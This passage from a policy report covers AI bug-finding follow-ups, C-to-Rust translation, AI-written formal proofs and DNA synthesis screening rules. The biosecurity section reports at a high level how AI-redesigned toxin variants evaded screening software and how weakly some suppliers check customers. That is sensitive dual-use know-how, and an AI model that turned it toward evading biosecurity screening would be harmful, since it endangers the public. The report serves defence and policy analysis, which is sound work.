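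Maintainers confirmed about two-thirds of each team's finds. Many of the rest may still be waiting for an answer, as six of Team Atlanta's first ten were in March, so they are not necessarily mistakes. Projects had patched 45 of the two teams' 87 finds, or 52%, whereas in the final the systems had repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found. The comparison is rough because the contest figure combines the best work of seven systems, but a lower share is unsurprising when a busy maintainer has to read and accept each patch.

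FuzzingBrain's record is surprising because only 23% of its patches in the final were correct. The contest had banned human help, but when working with real projects the team could hold back weak results and talk to maintainers. Diecks says the developers of CUPS, the printing software on many Linux computers, were very appreciative because the team sent patches and also extended the project's fuzzing harnesses. The extended harnesses will keep catching bugs after the team has moved on.

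Checking AI findings before reporting them has since become more common. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Of the other two prizewinners, Theori turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, and sells reviews to businesses, though it also works with open-source maintainers and has found flaws in Python, Linux and several widely used databases. Trail of Bits has kept mostly to open-source packages, and its research director, Trent Brunson, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling Buttercup would fundamentally change the company. DARPA's money therefore helped create a private business as well as public code, and that business has a financial reason to keep its version up to date.

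### Hospitals, utilities and their suppliers

DARPA's stated purpose was to protect critical infrastructure, but results have been most limited in that area. The agency has briefed several of the councils that American industries use to coordinate their security, including the health care council, and has introduced teams to operators and their suppliers. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, says these introductions have had mixed success. By spring 2026, Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations.

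According to Nighswander, some operators don't understand how an AI system would work in their setting, and some think their own security staff are good enough. Others want the help but can't get permission to accept it, which he calls the biggest limitation so far. More prize money for better flaw-finding would not remove any of these obstacles. Someone inside the organization has to approve the work, so a funder could help more by paying for template contracts or for staff who know a hospital's procedures.

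He doesn't list price among his reasons, although Cybersecurity Dive expects it to help the finalists. Their tools are free to download, while Brunson says a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on an AI company's model without realizing it and learn little from the bugs the model finds. But the finalists' systems still cost money to run because they use the same companies' models. Zhang and colleagues found that about 94% of the model spending in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The systems save money by using the models sparingly and leaving part of the work to conventional tools.

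Operators may have more use for the part of the systems that tests patches. Many run customized equipment and struggle to find out whether a patch will break it, if they can patch it at all. Carney says he spends much of his time with them discussing this. A tool that could show a hospital that an update was safe would address the delay in installing patches, which better flaw-finding does not reduce. No one has yet published results for this use.

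The most successful case so far is Trail of Bits' work with the US Department of Health and Human Services on medical devices. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of health-care providers and their suppliers, but gives no number. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system because researchers usually receive a medical device's software as a binary, without the source code, and language models work much less well on binaries. AIxCC had used only source code, which made it less useful for these devices, so the team relied more on its experience from the competition than on the code it had written there.

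Carney also expects operators to benefit without signing anything, because suppliers build open-source packages into their devices. Team Atlanta found flaws in U-Boot, a boot loader that starts up many small devices. A repair to U-Boot could eventually reach operators' equipment if the manufacturer ships an update and the owner installs it.

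## Programs to rewrite software or prove it correct

Repairing one flaw in U-Boot leaves the rest of the code unchanged, so a programmer can make the same kind of mistake again nearby. This happened in the Linux code that reads format information from video cameras. One function had a buffer overflow in 2008, and in 2024 it turned out to have another memory error of the same class, which someone had used to help unlock phones.

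Two other methods aim at whole classes of flaws. Developers can rewrite the code in a language that doesn't allow such flaws, or they can prove mathematically that the code doesn't contain them. Runtime Verification, a company that sells such proofs, chose the Linux camera code for an attempt to combine the two methods. DARPA funds rewriting through its TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) program. The *TRACTOR* page describes bug-finding tools as not enough, although DARPA was also running AIxCC.

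### Errors that a compiler rejects

Roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory errors in C or its relative C++, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). Wallach, who manages TRACTOR at DARPA, gives the example of a C program that sets aside eight characters of memory for a password. A longer password spills into the neighboring memory, where the program records whether the password was right, and can let a stranger in.

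Rust is a newer language that runs about as fast as C but has stricter rules. Here is a short program that breaks one of them:

```rust
fn main() {
    let photo = String::from("x-ray");
    drop(photo);
    println!("{}", photo);
}
```

The fourth line tries to read memory that the third has already freed, the same mistake as in the photo library described earlier. A C compiler would normally accept the equivalent code and produce a working program with a security flaw. The Rust compiler rejects it, because in Rust each piece of memory has one owner at a time. Passing `photo` to `drop` transfers ownership, so the program can no longer use `photo`.

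A compiler can't always tell in advance whether a program will read past the end of a list, so Rust checks while the program runs and stops it if necessary. This turns a possible break-in into a crash, which is much better but can still take down a service. Wallach attributes a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, to Rust code that stopped when it found a value missing.

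Rust also lets programmers switch off some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", which makes automatic translation harder to judge. The tool c2rust mechanically converts C into Rust full of unsafe code. In Wallach's example, it turns a three-line greeting program into more than 30 lines of Rust that, like the original, crash when the input is missing.

### TRACTOR's first results

TRACTOR aims to produce Rust code of the quality a skilled developer would write. DARPA (2024) announced the program in July 2024, citing language models as one reason to think this goal was now possible. Six teams started work in June 2025. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, led by the University of Wisconsin–Madison and including three other universities, received $5 million.

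MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) lists four criteria: whether the translation behaves correctly, is safe, and reads like normal Rust, and how fast it runs. The laboratory has published results on 150 C programs, but *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a rival translation tool, points out that these results are combined across teams, so outsiders cannot see whose tool failed on which program. Wallach thought it was too early to name winners or losers.

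Intel, which has one of the teams, published its own results in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026). It tried its tool on a second set of 80 projects, each with 150 to 3,000 lines of code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool translated 73 of them well enough to pass every test, and 75 when it could run the tests during translation and try again after a failure.

Translating a larger program went less smoothly. Arvinte and Cornelius translated the command-line version of libgit2, a library for working with the version-control system Git. The code has about 112,000 lines, and they deliberately left out its tests to see how much repair a translation would need. The translation compiled and contained no unsafe code, but `git blame` crashed immediately. In one place the new code compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents. In others the model had left file-handling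 functions empty, which the compiler accepts because an empty function does nothing unsafe.

A developer working with an AI agent fixed these problems in eight hours. The program then ran its benchmark without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. Other commands may still behave differently from the original.

The translation cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces of code, or some $2,500 in all, which is just over two cents a line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one covers only a draft that nobody has fully checked, but writing the code is clearly no longer the expensive part.

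It is still hard to show that the new program does what the old one did. Wallach stresses that TRACTOR ultimately has to persuade a team to abandon its C code, and old projects often lack good tests. AI can help write them. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small libraries, none with more than 3,500 lines. In the median library, the tests exercised 91% of the possible branches in the code, for $4.20.

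Safe Rust cannot fully reproduce the ways other programs call a C library, so a drop-in replacement needs some unsafe code at its interface. A maintainer who wants no unsafe code has to ask everyone who uses the library to adapt their programs. Mechanically translated code can also run more slowly. *Where Does the Performance Go?* (2026) investigates this slowdown across 20 projects.

### The Great Refactor

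The most ambitious plan for translating code is *The Great Refactor*, a proposal by Bradley and Sastry that IFP published. It calls for the US government to spend $100 million on rewriting 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. A new organization devoted solely to this task would concentrate on widely used libraries that have few resources and a history of severe flaws.

The budget is $1 a line, a thousandth of the industry estimate but more than 40 times what Intel spent on model use for libgit2. At Intel's rate, nearly all the money would be left for testing, review and persuasion, which seems about right. The difficulty is the number of people to persuade, since a hundred million lines equals nearly 900 projects the size of Intel's, and most will have maintainers who know C better than Rust.

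The plan still needed to secure the $100 million, from government or private sources, when the magazine IEEE Spectrum covered it, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. The summary also mentions a shortage of Rust experts.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement, called its specification. The proof covers every possible input by reasoning about the code. For instance, if a program reads item *i* of a list only after checking that *i* is a valid position, no input can make it read past the end of the list. A fuzzer can test only a sample of inputs, because even a ten-byte input has about 10^24 possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take some 38 billion years.

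Proofs about real programs are far too long to check by eye, so a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. AI-written patches have no comparable safeguard, so after the AIxCC final, experts had to reject many that had passed every test.

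Before AI, proving software correct took too much work for almost everyone. Kleppmann's example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else on a computer). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about one person-year for every 435 lines of code.

However, a checker confirms only that the code meets the specification, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a hospital wants a verified login function, and its specification requires that whenever the function returns "true", the password was correct. This function meets it:

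```rust
fn may_log_in(password: &str) -> bool {
    false
}
```

A password-checking function that never returns "true" meets the requirement to keep out anyone with a wrong password, but it also locks out every doctor. The hospital could rule out this useless version by also requiring the function to return "true" for the correct password. But a function that meets both requirements may still compare the password one letter at a time and stop at the first mismatch. An attacker who measures how long each refusal takes can then work out the password letter by letter. A proof that the function meets its specification doesn't rule out this attack, because the specification doesn't cover timing.

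As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work shifts to writing good specifications, which Tolmach and Klaus (2026) call the new bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with writing specifications, but the login example suggests they are right.

### Why ARIA changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI program. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the original goal as safety standards for advanced AI, based on methods that provide quantitative guarantees. ARIA planned to spend part of the money on building mathematical tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, and another part on a team that would develop AI systems able to use those tools. The team's work was planned to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

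ARIA cancelled that second part in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen no team.

The £18 million set aside for training AI went to the tools instead. ARIA's revised plan also gives a political reason for the change of direction. The original program assumed that countries might agree on a "gatekeeper" procedure for advanced AI, but timely agreement had become less likely, so the program turned toward making society more resilient.

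The tools are now meant for ordinary software and hardware as well. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now run over the open internet. An earlier DARPA program had shown that verified software could be meaningfully secure, and he hoped AI would make verification faster and cheaper.

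ARIA stopped its program because it expected the results to appear without its funding. Few funders do this, and ARIA did it before it had spent the money, which is the right time to ask whether the funding is needed. DARPA considered the same question and came to a different answer. In his slides, Wallach asks whether TRACTOR is still needed when language models are so good, and answers that someone still has to supply evidence that a translation is equivalent. Both decisions make sense because each agency moved toward work that better models would not do by themselves.

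### Proofs for 123 libraries

Dalrymple's forecast came true within a year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work in a few weeks with Theorem, a verification company.

The libraries' existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses test only the inputs that a fuzzer tries. They turned these tests into a much stronger statement, that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, which the Rocq proof checker accepted or rejected. Money spent on harnesses over the years, including by AIxCC teams that extended them, may therefore also help in proving software correct.

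The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total for the project at a billion. Either total is too much for anyone to read in full, but nobody has to if the specifications are right. OpenNET reports that the attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs.

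The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years shows how much less work proofs now take, but the two results prove different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. Most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, so a library that returned the wrong answer every time without crashing would pass. In one case Anthropic went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

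The proofs also hold only under narrow conditions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specific ways into the libraries, not every function. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, includes all its components in a single file and runs on a mathematical model of Linux. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.

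The proof probably doesn't cover the copy of a library on a hospital's server, because that copy runs on a different chip, from a different compiled file, and inside a larger program that may do several things at once. The proof is still very good evidence about the source code, since most memory errors would show up on either chip. This gap in coverage is also closing. On October 30, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux process on x86.

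The 123 libraries are also the successes. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

Flaws can also lie in the parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct. The programming blog kirancodes discusses a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the language Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and that code contained a buffer overflow.

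A similar misunderstanding arose over SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Its makers announced in October 2025 that they had joined with another company to verify all of its core components. A bug turned up later. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of the system, but someone who read only the announcement could easily have assumed that it had established more.

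### Whether the advantage lasts

Removing a class of flaws should help defenders for longer than repairing flaws one by one, because it leaves attackers with less to find however good their tools become. The earlier calculation assumed 100 flaws, with nine in ten repaired. Eliminating 70 outright and repairing nine in ten of the rest would cut the weaker attacker's chance of success from 39% to 14%, and cut the chance for an attacker four times better from 87% to 45%. Attackers also have little use for a translator, and a complete rewrite reveals much less about a flaw than a small patch that points to the line containing it.

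Verification could help attackers more than rewriting does, because a failed proof can reveal a bug. This happened hundreds of times for Anthropic, and an attacker could run the same search. A proof also applies to only one version of a program, so the next change requires a new proof. The Rust compiler repeats its checks every time a developer builds the program, with almost no extra work. Rust's guarantee is weaker than a proof's but more likely to survive years of maintenance by volunteers.

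The bigger limitation is that many serious attacks do not involve memory errors. The flaws in log4j, Apache Struts and React were all in Java or JavaScript, which already prevent most such errors. Rewriting all C code in Rust would not have prevented the Equifax breach, which exploited a flaw in Struts. It would have prevented Heartbleed, which was a memory error in C code that handled incoming messages. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs.

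As with a patch, maintainers have to accept rewritten software and users have to install it. By November 2026, projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported to them, and a maintainer that far behind has little time to review a complete rewrite. But one rewrite could spare the project many future reports. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends that cautious funders choose widely used projects of under 200,000 lines and have a concrete plan for getting the verified code adopted.

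Private investors have begun to pay for the tools. In October 2026 a new company called &Truth raised $70 million to build software that checks code and produces proofs others can inspect (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). That is nearly as much as ARIA's whole program. Investors have less reason to pay for rewriting a free library that nobody owns, or for the months a maintainer would need to learn to maintain the Rust version. Public or philanthropic money would probably make more difference there.

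## DNA synthesis screening and related biological defenses, 2023 to 2026

Philanthropists have paid for the basic tools of DNA screening, and any supplier can use them for free, but many still don't screen or do it badly. Software funders struggled to get busy maintainers to accept good repairs. DNA suppliers, by contrast, gain almost nothing from running even a perfect screening tool, so rules matter more here than they did for AIxCC.

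### How a supplier checks an order

A customer orders DNA by sending a supplier a string of letters, one for each nucleotide, the chemical unit of DNA and RNA. A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare the string with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it would produce. If the similarity passes a set threshold, a person reviews the order.

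Reviewers of flagged orders often find nothing wrong, because pathogens share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives and a customer who orders part of a dangerous virus may well work in a laboratory that studies it. Suppliers therefore have to check the customer as well as the sequence. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent standards from the US and UK governments, an international standards body and the industry's consortium, and finds that they largely agree. Under these standards, suppliers should confirm every customer's identity and, when an order includes a sequence of concern, also confirm that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the material.

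Suppose a university laboratory orders part of an Ebola gene to develop a diagnostic test. The supplier's software flags the order, a reviewer confirms that the customer works at the laboratory and that the laboratory studies viruses, and the supplier ships the DNA. If a stranger in a rented office placed the same order, the supplier should refuse it, keep a record and tell the authorities. Suppliers don't always do this. IFP's guide recounts how its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to their coworking space in 2025 without being asked any questions.

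Deciding which sequences belong in a DNA screening database is harder than searching it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) points out that governments do not organize their lists of dangerous agents by sequence, so suppliers have had to decide for themselves which DNA to flag. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of suppliers, tool developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences as a proposed common standard.

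Most of this work does not need AI. The two best-known free tools, the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA, mainly compare DNA orders with known hazards. SecureDNA also predicts which variants of a hazard would work the same way and adds them to what it looks for.

AI is already useful for checking customers, which used to mean reading through publication records, employers' websites and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210. If a supplier checked the customer again for every order, human review would add 7% to 20% to the price, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

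A more ambitious use of AI is to predict what a sequence would do in a cell, regardless of its similarity to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, then moving to more complex functions. As of July 2026, no such tool was ready for suppliers to use.

### Rare threats and false alarms

Lowering any screening tool's threshold for flagging DNA orders catches more of the dangerous orders but also flags more of the harmless ones. Because dangerous orders are so rare, almost every alarm is false, even with a very good tool.

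Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. The numbers are invented, and ten is probably far too high. The table compares three settings of the same tool.

| Setting | Dangerous orders caught | Harmless orders flagged | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,054 |
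| Strict | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,052 |

A reviewer who handled 20 alarms a day would see a real threat about once every 53 working days at the medium setting and about once a working year at the strict setting. When real threats are this rare, it is tempting to approve orders without careful review, so a tool that is better on paper could do worse in practice.

Cheaper reviews can also make a stricter screening setting affordable for a supplier. Moving from the medium to the strict setting catches 0.4 more dangerous orders a year and adds 40,000 reviews. If each review costs the same as one customer check, the added reviews would cost about $560,000 with human reviewers, or $1.4 million per additional dangerous order caught. With AI-assisted checks, they would cost about $47,000, or $118,000 per order. These figures illustrate the difference but are too low, because reviewing a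 flagged order takes more work than a routine customer check.

Under the US policy of November 2026, approved screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If they pass on every flag, investigators will receive thousands of reports about ordinary research. Suppliers will separately report concerns they could not resolve, and those reports should be much more useful.

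### Who paid for the tools

Philanthropy paid for much of the shared equipment of DNA screening, while governments paid for some of the underlying research and for test standards.

| Project | What it does | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | Free automated screening that keeps orders private | Philanthropy |
| Common Mechanism | Free open-source screening software | Philanthropy |
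| Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium | Sorts sequences by risk | Philanthropy at first, now partly members' dues |
| Stress tests of suppliers, 2024 and 2025 | Send test orders to see who asks questions | Sentinel Bio |
| Fourth Eon Bio | Develops AI that predicts what a sequence does | Sentinel Bio, among others |
| Test sequences for screening tools | Let suppliers check their software | US government, with industry |

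SecureDNA grew out of work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and researchers in several other countries. Its founding proposal argues for automating screening because the cost of human reviewers had kept some suppliers from screening at all, and because people could not monitor every machine that prints DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The design keeps the customer's order and the list of hazards secret, since a public list of new threats could give people ideas for causing harm.

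The Common Mechanism belongs to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit that began as an NTI project. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building the Common Mechanism and promoting its use, then moved to Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security program.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest philanthropic funders of biosecurity. It has supported Esvelt's research at MIT and NTI's biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio is smaller and more specialized. Besides the projects in the table, it is paying for a credential that a researcher could obtain once and show to every supplier and AI company. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

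The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded earlier work at BBN, a contractor whose screening software was later included in Microsoft's study. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed sets of test sequences with industry. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, by October 2025 both IBBIS and SecureDNA had used NIST's work to offer suppliers a blind pass-or-fail test.

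A list of suppliers that had passed such a test would measure uptake better than downloads of the software, because a company can install a tool and ignore its warnings. Most evidence about suppliers' behavior comes from test orders. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the nonprofit Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), describes one program of test orders that varied the customers' backgrounds and the sequences' levels of risk.

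IFP's summary is hard for outsiders to check because the researchers kept the details secret to avoid revealing which suppliers were weak. Its authors also work for Sentinel Bio, which paid for some of the testing. But suppliers and governments took part in the unpublished studies, and the authors would have little to gain from reporting that tools their own field had funded were going unused.

### Microsoft's test of screening software

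In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could redesign a known toxin so that screening software no longer recognized it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea on computers and found that it could. They told DNA suppliers and tool developers privately and helped them update their software. Almost two years later, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science*.

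The researchers used freely available protein design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through the kinds of screening software that DNA suppliers use. They did not make any of the proteins. According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants. After most of the developers updated their software, average detection rose to 72%.

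That figure understates how well the updated tools performed, because many of the variants would probably not work as toxins, and missing a harmless protein poses no risk. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The remaining 3% still matter because someone trying to misuse the technology would need only one working design, though they would also need laboratory work to find out which one it was.

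Later work was fairly reassuring. A laboratory study with harmless proteins found that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated software. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum length that the new US policy covers. The other two needed further updates, one because it flagged too many harmless sequences.

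Most of these researchers work for companies or nonprofits that make screening tools or sell DNA, so they have an interest in showing that screening works. But they expect software that looks for resemblance to become less effective as protein design improves, and they want it replaced before then with software that can recognize function.

The team withheld some data because files that help developers repair a tool could also help someone evade it. IBBIS holds the data and decides who may see them. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's cybersecurity staff about whom to tell during the project and adopted their practice of coordinated disclosure.

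The repair was much easier than most software repairs because a few developers supply the screening tools. A few updates could protect every supplier that used the tools, whereas thousands of hospitals may each have to install a software patch. The updates didn't address suppliers that don't screen. IFP argues that someone who can buy from one of those suppliers doesn't need AI, so it considers AI-designed evasion a lower priority than getting more companies to screen.

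NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another method, Google DeepMind's prototype SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could use the watermark to trace a design's origin, but only if the design tool had added one. The method could therefore speed up the approval of honest orders more easily than it could stop a determined attacker.

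### What novices could do with AI

The value of screening depends partly on how many people could use dangerous DNA if they obtained it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the relevant laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little biological training worked in a laboratory on the kinds of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone. The two groups began with almost the same laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale.

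About 5% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, which is not a significant difference. Only about nine people finished in all, far too few to reveal a moderate effect in either direction. The group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, according to IFP. If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about once in 7,000 trials. The evidence is weaker than that because the same people did all the tasks, but it still suggests that AI helped somewhat.

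AI made a clearer difference in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a set of long written questions about virology, on which novices with and without access did about equally well. Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge that novices lacked, but not the hands-on skill.

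The laboratory trial used models from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. Sentinel Bio, which co-funded the trial, expects it to be the last of its kind to find no effect. Sentinel Bio funds defenses, so it has some interest in the threat being taken seriously, but its guess is reasonable. If AI does make laboratory work easier, fewer obstacles will remain between a dangerous design and a dangerous virus, and screening will matter more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that a design, however it was produced, becomes a physical molecule only at synthesis.

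### Rules that make suppliers want the tools

In 2006 a commercial supplier sold someone a fragment of smallpox DNA without proper checks. Leading suppliers began voluntarily screening orders later that decade, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on the subject between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Most of the 18 were reports, letters and bills, so the increase reflects growing interest more than new requirements.

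In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the first screening rule tied to funding, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under President Biden's executive order on AI. It required anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had no direct duty to comply, but those that refused would lose these customers. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that other laws already forbid suppliers to sell certain toxin sequences to unauthorized buyers or to export certain other sequences without permission, so even suppliers that reject the framework must do some screening.

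The purchasing rule seems to have influenced companies abroad. At least one German supplier told IFP that it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants. But the rule only required suppliers to declare that they screened, and later test orders showed that some of those that made the declaration did not screen well.

President Trump withdrew Biden's order on AI in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after the deadline. In the meantime, ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told readers to wait for a new version. A small supplier deciding in 2025 whether to pay for screening could not have known what the government would require.

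The November 2026 policy keeps the purchasing rule but is much stricter about which suppliers qualify. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, an approved supplier must send every order of at least 50 nucleotides through a screening service that NIST has tested. The supplier must also check its customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and send its own test orders. According to NTI, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

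The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that an approved screening service has not authorized. The rule doesn't cover machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy those back but don't have to.

Biosecurity experts generally welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money it needs to do so much work in so little time. Esvelt worries about fragments too short for the rule to cover, and about the extra work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that people can also alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

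NIST's budget may be the most serious of these problems. The whole policy depends on tests that NIST must design and run, but the text makes those duties subject to available funding. If the tests come late or are too easy, the policy will resemble the self-declarations it replaced.

Most other governments have gone less far:

| Place | Rule | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
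| United States | National policy, November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded buyers | Loss of federal funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers generally, including those with private customers | Set by law | Pending in Congress |
| United Kingdom | Guidance, October 2024 | All suppliers, voluntarily | None | In effect |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
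| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies as well as public bodies | Left to a regulator | Stalled over genetically modified organisms |

The British guidance is voluntary but detailed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that, under the guidance, customers should declare when an order contains a sequence of concern, and suppliers should have customers update their information every 18 months. The government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. According to an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, cited by IFP, a British mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody has good evidence on either.

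China has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA and no national screening policy. Some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, also exists, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it. Access to American customers may be a stronger incentive. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40% of purchases, and that US rules covering the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US.

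The US bills would extend screening to private customers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter asking for such a law. FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter, stresses how broad the support is in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, since a law would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly designed law could protect large suppliers from small ones, and suggest clear public standards and competition among screening services as a remedy. Free screening tools would also help reduce this risk.

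NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What free tools achieve while screening is voluntary

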